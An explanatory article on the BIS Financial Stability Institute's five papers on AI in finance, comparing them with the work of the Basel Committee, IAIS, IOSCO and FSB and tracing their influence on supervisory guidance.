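# The BIS Financial Stability Institute's AI papers: relations with the standard setters and influence on supervision

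## What are the FSI's AI papers, and who writes them?

The Financial Stability Institute (FSI) is part of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, Switzerland. The BIS is owned by central banks and hosts several of the international bodies that write financial rules. The FSI helps financial supervisors put those rules into practice. Supervisors are the public authorities that check whether banks and insurers are sound and treat their customers properly. The FSI runs seminars and training, and it publishes papers. Five of these papers, published from August 2021 to September 2026, deal with artificial intelligence (AI) and the firms that supervisors oversee. They compare the laws, guidance and discussion papers that authorities in different countries have issued on the subject and, most recently, their warnings about AI-enabled cyber attacks. The FSI does not set standards, and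 banks, insurers and supervisors do not have to follow the papers.

### The FSI and its neighbours

The BIS and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision founded the institute together. The first tasks the BIS (1998) announced for it included seminars for senior policymakers and regional training for the officials who carry out policies. The mandate has stayed close to that, and the Financial Stability Institute's *About the FSI* now states it as "to assist supervisors worldwide in improving and strengthening their financial systems".

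The standards come from standard setters, which are international bodies, separate from the FSI, whose members agree on rules or principles that national authorities then apply. The standard setter for banks is the Basel Committee (BCBS). It has 45 members, all central banks or bank supervisors, from 28 jurisdictions, according to *International organizations*, a page by the KNF, Poland's financial supervisor. Under the BCBS's *Charter*, the Committee's decisions have no legal force, but members commit to writing the standards into domestic rules by an agreed date and to undergoing reviews of whether they have done so.

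The Committee's texts differ in how much they require of members. Standards are minimum requirements that the Committee expects members to implement in full. Guidelines add detail to standards. Texts on sound practices describe what supervisors or banks already do, so that members can compare their own practices.

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), which the BIS also hosts, issues principles, standards, guidance and supporting material for insurance supervision. Membership is voluntary and includes supervisors from more than 200 jurisdictions, whose markets account for 97% of the world's insurance premiums, according to the IAIS's *What we do*. The equivalent for securities markets is the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), based in Madrid. According to its fact sheet, IOSCO has 234 members, who regulate more than 95% of the world's securities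 markets. Neither association can compel a national authority to act, and their texts take effect when a country includes them in its own rules.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) looks across all these industries. The G20 set it up at its London summit in April 2009. According to Digital Watch's *Financial Stability Board*, its members include the finance ministries, central banks and supervisors of the G20 countries and a few other financial centres, as well as the standard setters themselves. Under its charter, the FSB helps align the standard setters' work and may develop standards with them where a gap falls outside their fields. It decides by consensus and reports to the G20, according to the FSB's *Organisational Structure and Governance*, and its decisions are not legally binding.

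The BIS Innovation Hub, which is part of the BIS like the FSI, has no member authorities of this kind. It builds and tests technology prototypes with central banks and publishes reports on them, which are not binding.

The BIS therefore runs or hosts five of these six bodies, all but IOSCO, which makes it easy to credit one of them with the authority of another. An FSI paper that compares national practice can look much like a Basel Committee text on sound practices. But the Committee adopts its texts by consensus among its members, while an FSI paper has two to four authors. The Committee also in principle puts drafts out for public comment, normally for 90 days, and must do so for standards. Its charter calls the FSI a joint initiative with the BIS, but in the chapter on consulting non-member authorities, alongside regional supervisors' groups and conferences. That chapter gives the FSI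 a role in spreading Basel standards outwards, but not in writing them.

The FSI nevertheless has close high-level contact with standard setters through its advisory board, which typically meets once a year to comment on the FSI's goals and draft programme. The general manager of the BIS presides, and the members include the chairs of the Basel Committee and of the IAIS executive committee, according to the FSI's membership list. No one on the list represents IOSCO or the FSB.

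### The five papers

Three of the papers belong to the series FSI Insights on policy implementation and two to the FSI Occasional Papers. In *Humans keeping AI in check* (Insights 35), Prenio and Yong (2021) examined what financial authorities had begun to expect of firms that use AI, and how far those expectations agreed. They gathered about 20 policy documents from nine jurisdictions, the OECD and the G20, and sorted the contents under common headings. They also interviewed the European Banking Authority (EBA), the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) and the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA).

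Prenio and Yong surveyed what authorities had published and supplemented it with four conversations. They did not poll supervisors at large about what they do. Most of the documents were discussion papers or statements of principle, and the European Union's AI law was then only a proposal. The headings (reliability, accountability, transparency, fairness and ethics) are partly Prenio and Yong's own work. Authorities use different words for similar ideas and group them differently, and Prenio and Yong note that they relied on their own judgment to divide them.

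Their main finding was that existing requirements on governance and on traditional models, meaning those without AI, already covered reliability, accountability and transparency. AI brought a stronger emphasis on fairness to customers, and with it a call for more human involvement in decisions.

Insights 63, *Regulating AI in the financial sector* (Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues, 2024), updated that work three years later, with Prenio and Yong again among its authors. In the meantime ChatGPT had appeared, and many governments had issued AI policies that apply to every industry. Crisanto and colleagues wanted to know how a financial supervisor could enforce such policies in practice, which they thought earlier papers had not explained well enough. They looked at newer guidance, particularly from seven jurisdictions, and worked through the problems in credit underwriting (deciding who gets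 a loan and on what terms) and insurance underwriting, two uses that the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk. Their overview of how firms use AI draws on desk research and discussions with financial institutions, so that part of the paper goes beyond official documents.

They found that the general AI policies and the existing financial rules stress the same themes, which may be why few financial authorities had written their own AI regulations. They still saw areas where supervisors might need to clarify or add to their rules, including staff expertise, dependence on outside AI suppliers and model risk management.

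Model risk management is the set of rules and practices by which a firm validates and monitors its models and limits its reliance on them. For example, if a bank uses a model to estimate how likely each borrower is to default, its staff have to document the model's theory, assumptions and limitations. People who did not help build the model have to test whether it is sound. The bank then has to keep checking that it still works as conditions change, and the board and senior management have to make sure all this happens. Riskier models need more frequent and intensive checks.

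All of that requires explainability, which Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) define in *Managing explanations* as the extent to which a model's output can be explained to a human. They distinguish it from interpretability, the extent to which a human can understand the model's inner workings. For example, a lender may be able to explain to a rejected applicant that the mortgage would have been approved with 15% less debt, but be unable to interpret the model by tracing how it reached its answer. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that usage is unsettled. NIST, the US standards agency, uses "explainability" for how a model reached a decision and "interpretability" for why.

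Occasional Paper 24, which draws this distinction, examines whether existing guidelines on model risk can cope with AI models that are hard to explain. It covers only six guidelines, from five countries, because few national authorities have any. It also leaves out texts that merely transpose international standards on capital models, such as the European Central Bank's guide. It concludes that explainability is implicit in many guidelines, and that the guidelines would be hard to meet with complex AI models.

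In *In data we trust?* (Insights 73), Crisanto, Currat and colleagues (2026) examine what authorities expect of firms that feed data to AI systems, especially generative AI, which produces content such as text or images. They reviewed cross-industry guidance, including that of data protection authorities, and the guidance of financial authorities in five jurisdictions. They found that financial authorities rely on general data protection law and on established guidance about data management, models and operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep services running through a disruption). They also saw early signs of convergence on privacy, quality, security and governance. One fundamental difficulty is that data protection law requires a person's record to be correct and complete, whereas the accuracy of an AI model is a matter of probability, so a firm can meet one standard of accuracy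 without meeting the other.

The most recent paper, *When machines attack* (Occasional Paper 28; Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), treats AI mainly as an external threat to financial firms. The authors wrote it in response to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026 and released only to selected organisations because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. They review other people's tests of such models, then describe how financial authorities in 11 jurisdictions responded. Many of the responses were less formal than regulation, such as letters to industry, speeches and a press conference. The authors found that authorities were reinforcing their existing rules on cyber risk and operational resilience, and pressing firms to act on them faster, especially in patching software, rather than creating separate regimes for AI.

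| Paper | Jurisdictions in the sample | Evidence besides official documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prenio and Yong, Insights 35, August 2021 | EU, France, Germany, Hong Kong, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Singapore, UK, US | Interviews with the EBA, EIOPA, MAS and PRA |
| Crisanto and colleagues, Insights 63, December 2024 | Particularly Brazil, China, EU, Qatar, Singapore, UK, US | Desk research and discussions with financial institutions |
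| Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, Occasional Paper 24, September 2025 | Canada, Japan, United Arab Emirates, UK, US | Academic work on explaining AI models |
| Crisanto and colleagues, Insights 73, March 2026 | China, EU, Singapore, UK, US | Industry surveys by other bodies |
| Crisanto and colleagues, Occasional Paper 28, September 2026 | Australia, Canada, EU, Germany, Hong Kong, Japan, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, UK, US | Tests of AI models by other bodies; comments from the authorities covered |

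Only the UK and the US appear in all five samples, while the EU and Singapore appear in four. The authors name 18 jurisdictions across the whole set. The selection changes each time, so a difference between an earlier and a later paper need not mean that practice has changed.

### Whose views they are

Nine people wrote the five papers. Jeffery Yong is an author of four, and Jermy Prenio and Juan Carlos Crisanto are each authors of three. Agreement between one paper and the previous one therefore partly reflects the same people holding the same views.

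Two of the nine came from central banks outside the BIS. Cris Benson Leuterio, a co-author of Insights 63, listed an address at Bangko Sentral ng Pilipinas, the central bank of the Philippines, and Wenguang Wu, a co-author of Insights 73, listed one at the People's Bank of China. FSI staff often write papers in the series with people from supervisory agencies and central banks. Insights 73 includes China in its sample, but the Philippines is not among the seven jurisdictions that Insights 63 singles out.

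Each paper opens with a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and do not necessarily reflect those of the BIS or of the Basel-based committees and standard setters. In the two papers from 2026, the disclaimer also covers the BIS's member central banks, including the People's Bank of China. Publication of a paper does not mean that the BIS or a co-author's employer endorses it.

Four of the five papers also carry the line "Authorised by the Chair of the FSI, Fernando Restoy." The exception is Occasional Paper 24, which lists Restoy as an author. The front matter does not explain what authorisation involves. It means at least that the head of the institute allowed the paper to be published under the FSI's name, an approval that a private working paper lacks. It is not evidence that the Basel Committee or the IAIS agreed to anything in the paper. Occasional Paper 24 is probably the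 best guide to thinking at the top of the institute because Restoy helped write it, but the same disclaimer applies to him as to his colleagues.

Outsiders sometimes see drafts. In the cyber paper, Crisanto and colleagues thank the authorities of the jurisdictions they cover for their comments. Such comments help check the facts about each country, though they also give the authorities some say in how the paper portrays them. This review is not equivalent to the consultation that a Basel standard goes through, and the authors have not claimed that it is. Prenio and Yong presented the first paper as a "snapshot" of existing approaches, from which other authorities could take whatever suited their local circumstances.

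## How do the papers relate to the Basel Committee, the IAIS and IOSCO?

Insights 35, the first of the FSI's AI papers, compares national guidance on AI with existing international standards for banks and insurers. In August 2021 Prenio and Yong found no international standard or guidance specifically on AI in finance, but they found that standards written for other purposes covered most of what authorities wanted from firms that use AI. The main exception was fairness to bank customers. Later FSI papers also build on the standard setters' texts, but there is much less sign that the papers have influenced the standard setters. The Basel Committee published a newsletter on AI in 2022 and a long report on digital finance in 2024. Neither cites Insights 35, the only one of the five papers that existed at the time.

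### How the AI principles match existing standards

Prenio and Yong compared the five principles they had found in AI guidance with existing texts, chiefly the baseline standards for supervisors, which are the Basel Core Principles (BCP) for banks and the Insurance Core Principles (ICP) for insurers. The table below splits their list by industry. "Technical provisions" are the sums that an insurer sets aside to pay future claims.

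| AI principle | Standards for banks | Standards for insurers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability | BCP 15 (risk management); principles on risk data; rules on credit risk models, market risk models and stress tests | ICP 16 (enterprise risk management); ICP 17 (capital adequacy); rules on valuing technical provisions |
| Accountability | BCP 14 (corporate governance); BCP 15; the Basel Committee's governance principles; rules on credit, market and operational risk models and stress tests | ICP 7 (corporate governance); ICP 17; rules on valuing technical provisions |
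| Transparency | Rules on credit risk models, market risk models and stress tests | ICP 17; rules on valuing technical provisions |
| Fairness | None | ICP 19 (conduct of business); a standard for the boards of internationally active groups |
| Ethics | BCP 29 (abuse of financial services); the Basel Committee's principles on governance, operational risk and compliance | ICP 5 (suitability of persons); ICP 7; ICP 8 (risk management and internal controls) |

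The match is closest on reliability. BCP 15 requires regular, independent validation and testing of banks' risk models. The more detailed rules on models for calculating capital require a bank to show that its method is sound, fits its purpose and predicts well, and to check that the data are accurate, complete and appropriate. These requirements apply whether or not the model uses AI.

The standards make the board and senior management ultimately responsible for models and require them to understand the models' limits. AI guidance repeats this, but it treats human intervention mainly as a necessary protection against unfair or unethical decisions. The Basel rules on credit risk models instead require a bank to identify the cases in which its staff override the model and to track the outcomes of those cases separately.

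The existing standards cover only part of the transparency set out in AI guidance. They require firms to document a model's design and assumptions so that supervisors and auditors can examine them. Under AI guidance, firms should also tell customers when AI has contributed to a decision, which data it used and how the data affected the result. Prenio and Yong thought this expectation was specific to AI, although consumers in the US already have similar rights over their credit reports.

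Most of the model standards on the list concern models that measure risk or determine capital. A chatbot that answers customers' questions does neither, so only the more general standards on governance and risk management would apply to it. The claim that existing standards cover AI is therefore much stronger for a bank's capital model than for many of the newer uses.

Ethics comes up throughout the Insurance Core Principles but in only one of the Basel Core Principles. The Basel Committee covers it in separate texts, for example by making the board responsible for a code of conduct. Prenio and Yong also looked at data privacy, dependence on outside suppliers and operational resilience, which fall outside the five principles. They judged existing texts sufficient on all three, except for the risk that many firms come to depend on the same few suppliers.

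### The same biased model at a bank and at an insurer

Suppose a software company sells one scoring model to a bank, which uses it to decide on loans, and to an insurer, which uses it to set premiums. The model learned from past decisions in which firms accepted few people from a certain district, so it gives people from that district worse scores than their circumstances justify.

ICP 19 requires insurers to treat customers fairly, to have policies for doing so, and to consider the interests of different types of customer when developing products. An insurance supervisor who follows the principle can therefore object to unfair treatment in itself, even if the insurer's model is profitable and predicts well overall.

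A bank supervisor has to rely on other rules. Those on validation and data quality might expose the problem, because the scores for people from the district are inaccurate. But if few applicants live there, the errors will barely affect the model's overall accuracy, and the model could pass. Prenio and Yong suggested that supervisors might also apply the broader governance standards, though they noted that these had not focused on fairness. They attributed the difference to the supervisors' mandates. Most insurance supervisors have an explicit duty to oversee how firms treat customers, whereas the Basel Committee's standards are prudential, meaning they aim to keep banks sound. Unfair lending becomes a prudential problem only when it threatens the bank, for instance if a scandal leads customers to withdraw their money.

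ICP 19 contains a general duty of fair treatment but does not settle which differences in treatment count as discrimination. Insurers routinely charge different customers different prices, and Prenio and Yong mention lower premiums for careful drivers as a "good" bias that some people would want to preserve. Banks may still be subject to national law against discrimination. In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics, and the EU and South Africa also have laws against discrimination in consumer finance. The gap in the Basel standards matters most where national consumer law does not explicitly mention discrimination.

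Banks face this problem in practice. A case study in the Basel Committee's *Digitalisation of finance* (2024) describes Italian lenders that use machine learning for credit scoring. Only half of them had developed standards on fairness. They removed sensitive variables such as gender and age from the data, which leaves in other variables related to them. In the example above, a bank could delete every applicant's ethnicity and still discriminate by district. The Italian lenders were also developing tools to identify the reasons for a rejection, but they shared the results only internally, not with customers.

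### What the papers ask for

In 2021 Prenio and Yong concluded that standard setters had scope to develop international guidance or standards on AI. But they reported that the authorities they covered considered the common principles already well understood and accepted, and so saw little need for more high-level standards.

These positions are compatible if they concern different texts and different readers. The authorities in the sample had already published something on AI, and firms were now asking for practical detail. A bank might know that its models must be transparent, for example, but not what kind of explanation of a neural network its supervisor will accept. Prenio and Yong thought that standard setters could identify good practice on such questions once authorities had developed more specific approaches. They also thought that jurisdictions at an early stage of digital change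 could use an international standard as a minimum benchmark. They expected standards to come "eventually", after authorities had exchanged more experience.

Some tension remains, however, because Prenio and Yong based their case for international standards on the common themes that had emerged, which are the same high-level principles that the authorities considered well understood. Prenio and Yong also saw continuing benefits in principles-based guidance. A supervisor new to the subject might find a short international statement useful, even if Singapore's supervisor would not, but it would mostly record what authorities had already agreed.

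Insights 63 asks less of the standard setters. Internationally, it mainly calls for a shared lexicon, beginning with a definition of AI. Crisanto and colleagues noted that authorities were moving towards the OECD's definition, which the IAIS considered a useful reference, but that many jurisdictions still had their own definitions. Broad definitions can include basic statistical models that financial firms have used for decades. Without a common definition, authorities also struggle to collect comparable information on how firms use AI, and Crisanto and colleagues called the existing data "anecdotal at best". They proposed that public and private bodies develop the lexicon together, and did not assign it to any one standard setter.

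They addressed their other requests to financial authorities in general. They thought rules might need clarification or revision in six areas: governance, staff skills, model risk management, data governance, new types of provider, and outside suppliers. On governance, for example, authorities might specify who is responsible at each stage of an AI system's life and when a human should intervene. On model risk, they pointed out that some authorities' rules apply only to models used for regulatory purposes, such as calculating capital. They suggested these authorities consider rules for every type of model a firm uses, which would cover the chatbot that the capital standards leave out. On suppliers, they saw a growing case for direct oversight of the few large technology companies that provide cloud and AI services. Most authorities still rely on each bank or insurer to manage the risks from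 its own suppliers.

In Insights 73, Crisanto and colleagues treat the Basel Committee's *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (BCBS 239) as a key reference for data management. The Committee published these principles in 2013 to help banks produce accurate and reliable data on their risks. They are directly useful when an AI model uses the same data, such as records of which borrowers missed payments, but are likely to be less useful for a language model that a bank buys from a supplier, because the bank may not be able to see what data went into it.

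Crisanto and colleagues warn that frameworks designed for traditional uses of data, or for earlier AI, might not capture the full complexity of generative AI. They suggest that financial authorities issue tailored guidance on data governance, quality, security and dependence on suppliers. Over time, they would like a comprehensive policy framework for AI data.

### What the standard setters did

The Basel Committee published its *Newsletter on artificial intelligence and machine learning* in 2022, seven months after Insights 35 appeared. The newsletter summarises the Committee's internal discussions and states that it creates no new guidance or expectations. The Committee planned further work on whether people can understand and explain a model's results, who is accountable for decisions based on AI, and what wider use of AI could mean for the resilience of banks and for financial stability.

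The newsletter has no references. Its overlap with Insights 35 on explainability and accountability is weak evidence of influence, because both subjects were already prominent in the national documents that Prenio and Yong reviewed, several of which were written by members of the Committee. The Committee acknowledged that models can reproduce biases in their data and lead to unethical outcomes, but it did not include fairness, where Prenio and Yong had found the clearest gap, among the three subjects for further work.

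In September 2022 the Basel Committee discussed AI again, this time including applications that banks obtain from third parties. Members agreed to keep assessing developments and to exchange best practices. Prenio and Yong had recommended that such exchanges continue, but as a step towards possible international standards.

The Basel Committee's 2024 report on digital finance covers AI alongside cloud computing, distributed ledgers and the interfaces through which banks share data. The report is based on research, discussions among supervisors, a survey of members and of supervisors from non-member countries, and conversations with outside experts and firms. Its conclusions are again not formal standards or guidance.

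This report does cite the FSI twice, in its glossary. A 2018 paper on insurers' use of cloud services is one of three sources for the definition of cloud computing, and a 2023 paper on crypto is the source for part of the definition of cryptoassets. These citations show that the Committee's staff knew the FSI's work, but they do not support any of the report's conclusions about AI. For its definition of AI the Committee cited the FSB, and its references include the AI principles of the Singapore and Hong Kong authorities, which Prenio and Yong had also reviewed. The Committee could therefore reach similar conclusions without relying on the FSI. The references also include a BIS Bulletin on language models by Pérez-Cruz, who later co-wrote Occasional Paper 24, and a colleague. The Bulletin is BIS research, not an FSI publication.

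In at least one case, an idea seems to have passed from the Committee to the FSI. In May 2024, the Committee suggested that supervisors could support good data governance by assessing the range of practices across banks and communicating about better ones. Seven months later, Insights 63, by Crisanto and colleagues, made almost the same suggestion and cited a 2024 Basel Committee text for it. Similar wording in an FSI paper and a Basel document can therefore reflect the Committee's influence on the FSI.

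The Basel Committee's more recent work has approached AI through suppliers and cyber security. In December 2025 it published principles on third-party risk, which matters for AI because banks often buy their models from other companies. In May 2026 it discussed how malicious use of the most advanced models could change the speed and scale of cyber incidents. The FSI published Occasional Paper 28 on the same threat four months later, so the finished paper cannot have prompted the discussion.

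The Basel Committee's *Information and communication technology (ICT) risk management* (2026) followed in June. It compares how banks and supervisors in different jurisdictions deal with non-malicious technology incidents, so it leaves out the attacks that concern the FSI. When the Committee released it, it described the practices as possible reference points that banks and supervisors could adapt, and repeated that it would monitor AI models and their implications for cyber security. As of June 2026, then, the Committee was still monitoring AI and exchanging views on it, much as it had been in 2022.

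The IAIS gave its members more direct help in July 2025, when it published an application paper on AI. Application papers explain how supervisors can apply the existing Insurance Core Principles to a subject, and they add no new requirements. Prenio and Yong said in 2021 that firms wanted practical guidance similar to this, but demand for it was already widespread, so the similarity does not show that the FSI prompted the IAIS paper.

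IOSCO consulted on AI in capital markets in March 2025 and published a toolkit for supervisors in May 2026. The FSI papers are less useful in this field. Crisanto and colleagues say that Insights 63 focuses mainly on banks and insurers. Prenio and Yong mention robo-advisers, which recommend investments automatically, as an example of how consumers benefit from AI. But their comparison includes no IOSCO standards, so a securities supervisor could not use it to find which existing standards apply to that advice.

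### Does finance need standards specific to AI?

The IAIS concluded that its existing principles are sufficient for AI, and much of the reasoning in Insights 63 supports that view. Crisanto and colleagues argued that AI does not currently appear to create new kinds of risk for financial firms, although it can make familiar ones worse. They considered it more practical to require the same results from firms whatever technology they use, because a rule that depends on a definition of AI may date quickly. They also cited an early 2024 OECD survey of 49 jurisdictions, in which most respondents planned no new regulations on AI in finance. The survey is good evidence of what authorities intended, but it does not show that the existing rules work.

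The main argument for something more specific is that those rules are difficult to apply. For example, a bank normally needs its supervisor's approval before it makes a significant change to an internal capital model, but a machine learning model may adjust itself whenever it receives new data. As Prenio and Yong pointed out, it would make no sense to seek approval for every adjustment, so supervisors may have to redefine what counts as a change.

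Models from outside suppliers raise a harder problem. Crisanto and colleagues agree with the existing principle that a bank remains accountable for a service it buys. But if a rejected borrower asks for an explanation and the decision depended largely on a supplier's general-purpose model, the bank may not know enough to give one. Supervisors can hold the bank responsible, but that doesn't ensure the customer gets an adequate answer.

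The Basel Committee found in 2024 that some banks were cautious about AI partly because they did not know what supervisors expected on accountability, fairness and explainability. More detailed expectations do not always help, however. Prenio and Yong report that when the French supervisor consulted on levels of explanation for AI models, the most demanding level would have required a line-by-line review of the code and a full analysis of the data. Some firms thought this was impossible.

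Most of these difficulties seem to call for interpreting existing standards, which an application paper like the IAIS's can do. Fairness in banking is different because the Basel Committee has no equivalent of ICP 19 to interpret. But a new Basel standard is not the obvious remedy, because researchers have proposed more than 20 mathematical definitions of fairness and bank supervisors often have neither the mandate nor the expertise to choose among them. Prenio and Yong instead suggested making non-discrimination an explicit aim of consumer protection law. The same test would then apply to a loan decision whether an AI system, a traditional model or a loan officer made it.

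## How are the papers tied to the FSB's reports and the BIS Innovation Hub?

The closest tie between the FSI's AI papers and the FSB's work is a footnote in the FSB's June 2026 consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The footnote cites Occasional Paper 24 on the weaknesses of methods for explaining AI models. The FSI has borrowed more visibly from the FSB, taking definitions from one FSB report and summarising another. The BIS Innovation Hub also works on explaining AI models, but by building software for supervisors. Its description of the project mentions no role for the FSI.

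### The FSB's reports from 2017 to 2025

The FSB published its first report on AI in finance in November 2017, almost four years before Insights 35. The report covered how AI might affect the stability of the financial system. The FSB expected AI to help firms process information more efficiently, for instance when they assess borrowers. It also saw risks if many firms came to depend on a few technology companies outside supervisors' reach, or used models that nobody could interpret or audit.

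Prenio and Yong took their definitions of AI and machine learning from this report. This shows that they knew the FSB's work and wanted to use the same terms, but they based their conclusions on the national documents they compared. The FSB has since changed its definition of AI. Its 2026 glossary defines AI in almost the same words as the OECD, as other authorities had already begun to do, but still describes machine learning as algorithms that "optimise automatically through experience".

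The FSB updated its analysis in November 2024. The FSI later summarised the update for supervisors in the BIS's *Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2025). The FSB singled out four vulnerabilities:

- **Dependence on third parties.** A few companies supply most of the specialised hardware and cloud services, so a failure at one of them could disrupt many financial firms.
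- **Market correlations.** Firms that use similar models and training data may buy and sell at the same time, which makes price swings larger.
- **Cyber risk.** AI makes sophisticated attacks easier for criminals, and attackers can also corrupt the data from which a firm's own model learns.
- **Model risk, data quality and governance.** Firms find it hard to validate and monitor a model if they cannot explain it or do not know what data went into it.

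The FSB also warned that criminals could use generative AI for fraud, and that disinformation could set off a bank run or a sudden market crash.

Most of these subjects also appear in the FSI's papers, but the FSB examined them for risks to the financial system as a whole, which it was set up to find. Suppose 20 banks buy the same credit model. The FSI's papers deal with whether each bank has tested the model, can explain its decisions and has someone accountable for it. All 20 might satisfy their supervisors on these points. But if the model overstates the risk of lending to small firms in a recession, all 20 will cut their lending at once and make the recession worse. A supervisor who examines one bank at a time could easily miss this.

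Insights 63 appeared a month after the FSB's update, so the FSB could not have cited it. The FSB found that authorities had too little information on how widely firms use AI, and it recommended surveys, regulatory reporting and public disclosure. In Insights 63, Crisanto and colleagues similarly thought the existing data anecdotal, and they wanted a shared lexicon. Because the two publications came out only a month apart, the resemblance is poor evidence that either body influenced the other.

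In October 2025 the FSB returned to the subject with a report on how authorities can monitor AI adoption. It found that authorities were still at an early stage, relied heavily on surveys and lacked common definitions. A survey can show how many banks use a particular supplier's model, but the effect of that supplier failing is much harder to measure, because it depends on what each bank uses the model for and how quickly the bank could replace it. Eight months later the FSB wrote only that adoption "appears to have accelerated" since 2024, at a pace that varied between firms, industries and countries.

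### The consultation on 12 sound practices

The FSB moved much closer to the FSI's field in its June 2026 consultation, when it proposed 12 sound practices that individual firms could use to manage AI, rather than examining what AI might do to the financial system. Four of the practices concern the governance of the whole organisation, such as the board's role and the allocation of responsibilities. Six concern individual AI applications, from the first risk assessment to human oversight once they are in use. The last two cover cyber security and outside suppliers.

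The FSB describes the practices as a menu and states that they are not an international standard. A small firm, or one that uses AI only for minor tasks, can apply just the relevant ones. The FSB addresses the practices mainly to boards and senior managers, while the FSI writes chiefly for supervisors, so the two may present the same advice differently. For example, the FSI might suggest that authorities clarify who is accountable for an AI system, while the FSB suggests that the firm decide and document this.

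The consultation's reference list contains two FSI items, Occasional Paper 24 and the FSI's summary of the FSB's own 2024 report. The FSB cites the summary for the claim that AI can improve analysis and decisions while cutting costs. This citation is almost no evidence of the FSI's independent influence, because the summary restates what the FSB had already found. The FSB also cites the Basel Committee's 2024 report on digital finance and speeches by three officials for the same uncontroversial point.

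Insights 35, 63 and 73 are missing from the list. Insights 73, on data for AI, came out in March 2026, early enough to be included, since the FSB cited several documents from April and May. The consultation has a section on data governance, and some of its advice resembles concerns raised in Insights 73, for example that firms may be unable to inspect the data behind a supplier's model.

The FSB seems to have gone directly to the kind of material that the FSI compares. Its references include guidance from Singapore, Hong Kong, Canada, Japan, Switzerland and the UK. On the most capable AI models and cyber security, it cited statements by the Australian, Canadian and UK authorities from April and May 2026. The FSI didn't compare the responses of authorities in those and other countries until September, in Occasional Paper 28. Many of these authorities are members of the FSB, so it doesn't much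 need the FSI to tell it what they have published. A paper with its own argument is more useful to the FSB, which may be why Occasional Paper 24 is the one it cited.

### What Occasional Paper 24 argues

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues begin by pointing out that firms need to explain their models to be accountable, comply with regulation and keep their customers' trust, but that some of the most capable models, such as large language models, are very hard to explain. These models contain huge numbers of interacting parameters. According to Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative*, the paper treats it as impractical to attribute such a model's output conclusively to particular combinations of inputs.

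Firms can instead use techniques that estimate, after the model has produced a result, how much each input contributed. An invented example shows how these work and why they can disagree. A bank's model puts the average applicant's risk of default at 5%, and one applicant's at 15% because her debt is higher and her income lower. The model would put her risk at 9% if she had her actual debt but an average income, and at 7% if she had her actual income but average debt.

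The share of the extra 10 percentage points that is due to her debt depends on how it is calculated. If the bank adds the debt first, debt accounts for 4 points and income for 6. If it adds the income first, income accounts for 2 and debt for 8. A widely used method, based on Shapley values, averages the two orders and attributes 6 points to debt and 4 to income. Another method measures how far her risk would fall if one input returned to the average, which gives 8 points for debt and 6 for income. Both calculations are correct, but they measure slightly different things, and nothing in the model determines which is the true explanation. With hundreds of inputs, there are too many orders to check, so the methods usually approximate.

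According to Global Relay, the paper lists this lack of a true answer to check explanations against as a limitation. An explanation may also misrepresent how the model reached its decision. It may change drastically after a tiny change in the data, so that two nearly identical applicants receive different reasons. An explanation that holds for one group of customers may not hold for others.

These weaknesses are one reason complex AI models have trouble meeting the guidelines on model risk. Validators have to judge whether a model is sound, and unreliable explanations don't help them much.

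Pérez-Cruz and colleagues conclude that regulators may have to accept a trade-off between explainability and performance, in which a firm could use a model that is hard to explain if it performs better and the firm adds adequate safeguards. They think this could benefit customers and risk management, since a more accurate model may catch problems that a simpler one misses.

The authors are more cautious about models that determine how much capital a bank must hold. Here, regulators could restrict complex AI models to certain types of risk and exposure, or impose an output floor, which limits how far a model can reduce the requirement. The Basel standards already contain a floor for banks' internal models, set at 72.5% of the result from the standard formulas. If those formulas gave a bank a requirement of €100 million and its own models gave €60 million, the bank would need €72.5 million.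 The floor limits the damage from an undetected error, though it does not make the model easier to understand. The authors also want regulators to train their staff to evaluate AI models.

This trade-off is difficult because a firm has to know that the complex model is better. It can compare the models on past data, but conditions change, and explaining a model is one way to notice that its logic no longer applies. The advantage may also be small. In one of the FSB's case studies, a large international bank built a machine learning model for its trading business, expecting it to outperform the existing non-AI model. The new model did not consistently perform better in tests, and its training data did not represent the data it would be used on. The bank postponed the project and kept the old model.

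### What the FSB took from the paper

In its section on explainability, the FSB cites Occasional Paper 24 for one sentence, where it tells firms that explanation methods vary in scope and maturity, have limitations that can add to uncertainty, work only under certain conditions and can involve trade-offs. The FSB then advises firms to use these methods alongside other controls, avoid relying on a single method and, where appropriate, combine two or more. This advice follows naturally from the cited sentence, so the paper may have contributed to it, but the FSB does not credit the FSI with it.

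The rest of the section has several points in common with the paper, and the FSB attributes them to other bodies or to nobody.

| Subject | Occasional Paper 24 | FSB consultation | Source the FSB cites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limits of explanation methods | They can be inaccurate and unstable | They have limitations and can add uncertainty | Occasional Paper 24 |
| Controls when explanation is limited | Firms need adequate safeguards | Firms use "compensating controls" | IAIS application paper; European Central Bank guide to internal models |
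| Explainability and performance | Better performance can justify less explainability | The same, depending on the use | None |
| Meaning of "explainability" | Whether people can explain the output | Whether people can understand how inputs lead to outputs | None |

Compensating controls are the most important case because they closely resemble the safeguards that Occasional Paper 24 called for. The FSB lists stricter limits on what a model may do, comparison with a rival model, stress tests, better data governance, more testing and closer human oversight. If these controls cannot reduce the risk to a level the firm accepts, the firm considers a more explainable model, even one that performs worse. The FSB's footnote credits the IAIS and the European Central Bank, which both published their texts in July 2025, two months before the FSI's paper. Without the footnote, a reader could easily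 have concluded that the idea came from the FSI.

The definitions also suggest that the FSB did not borrow wholesale from the FSI. The FSB puts much of what Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call interpretability under explainability, and describes interpretability as how easily people can predict what a model will do. If the drafters had started from the FSI's framework, they would probably have kept its distinction between the two or explained why they dropped it.

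The two texts agree more closely on the trade-off between explainability and predictive performance. The FSB accepts that a less explainable model may be justified for detecting fraud if it predicts better, and says that credit decisions and insurance underwriting may call for more explainability because they affect customers so much. It does not discuss the paper's ideas about capital models in this section, which is unsurprising because regulators impose output floors and the FSB was advising firms.

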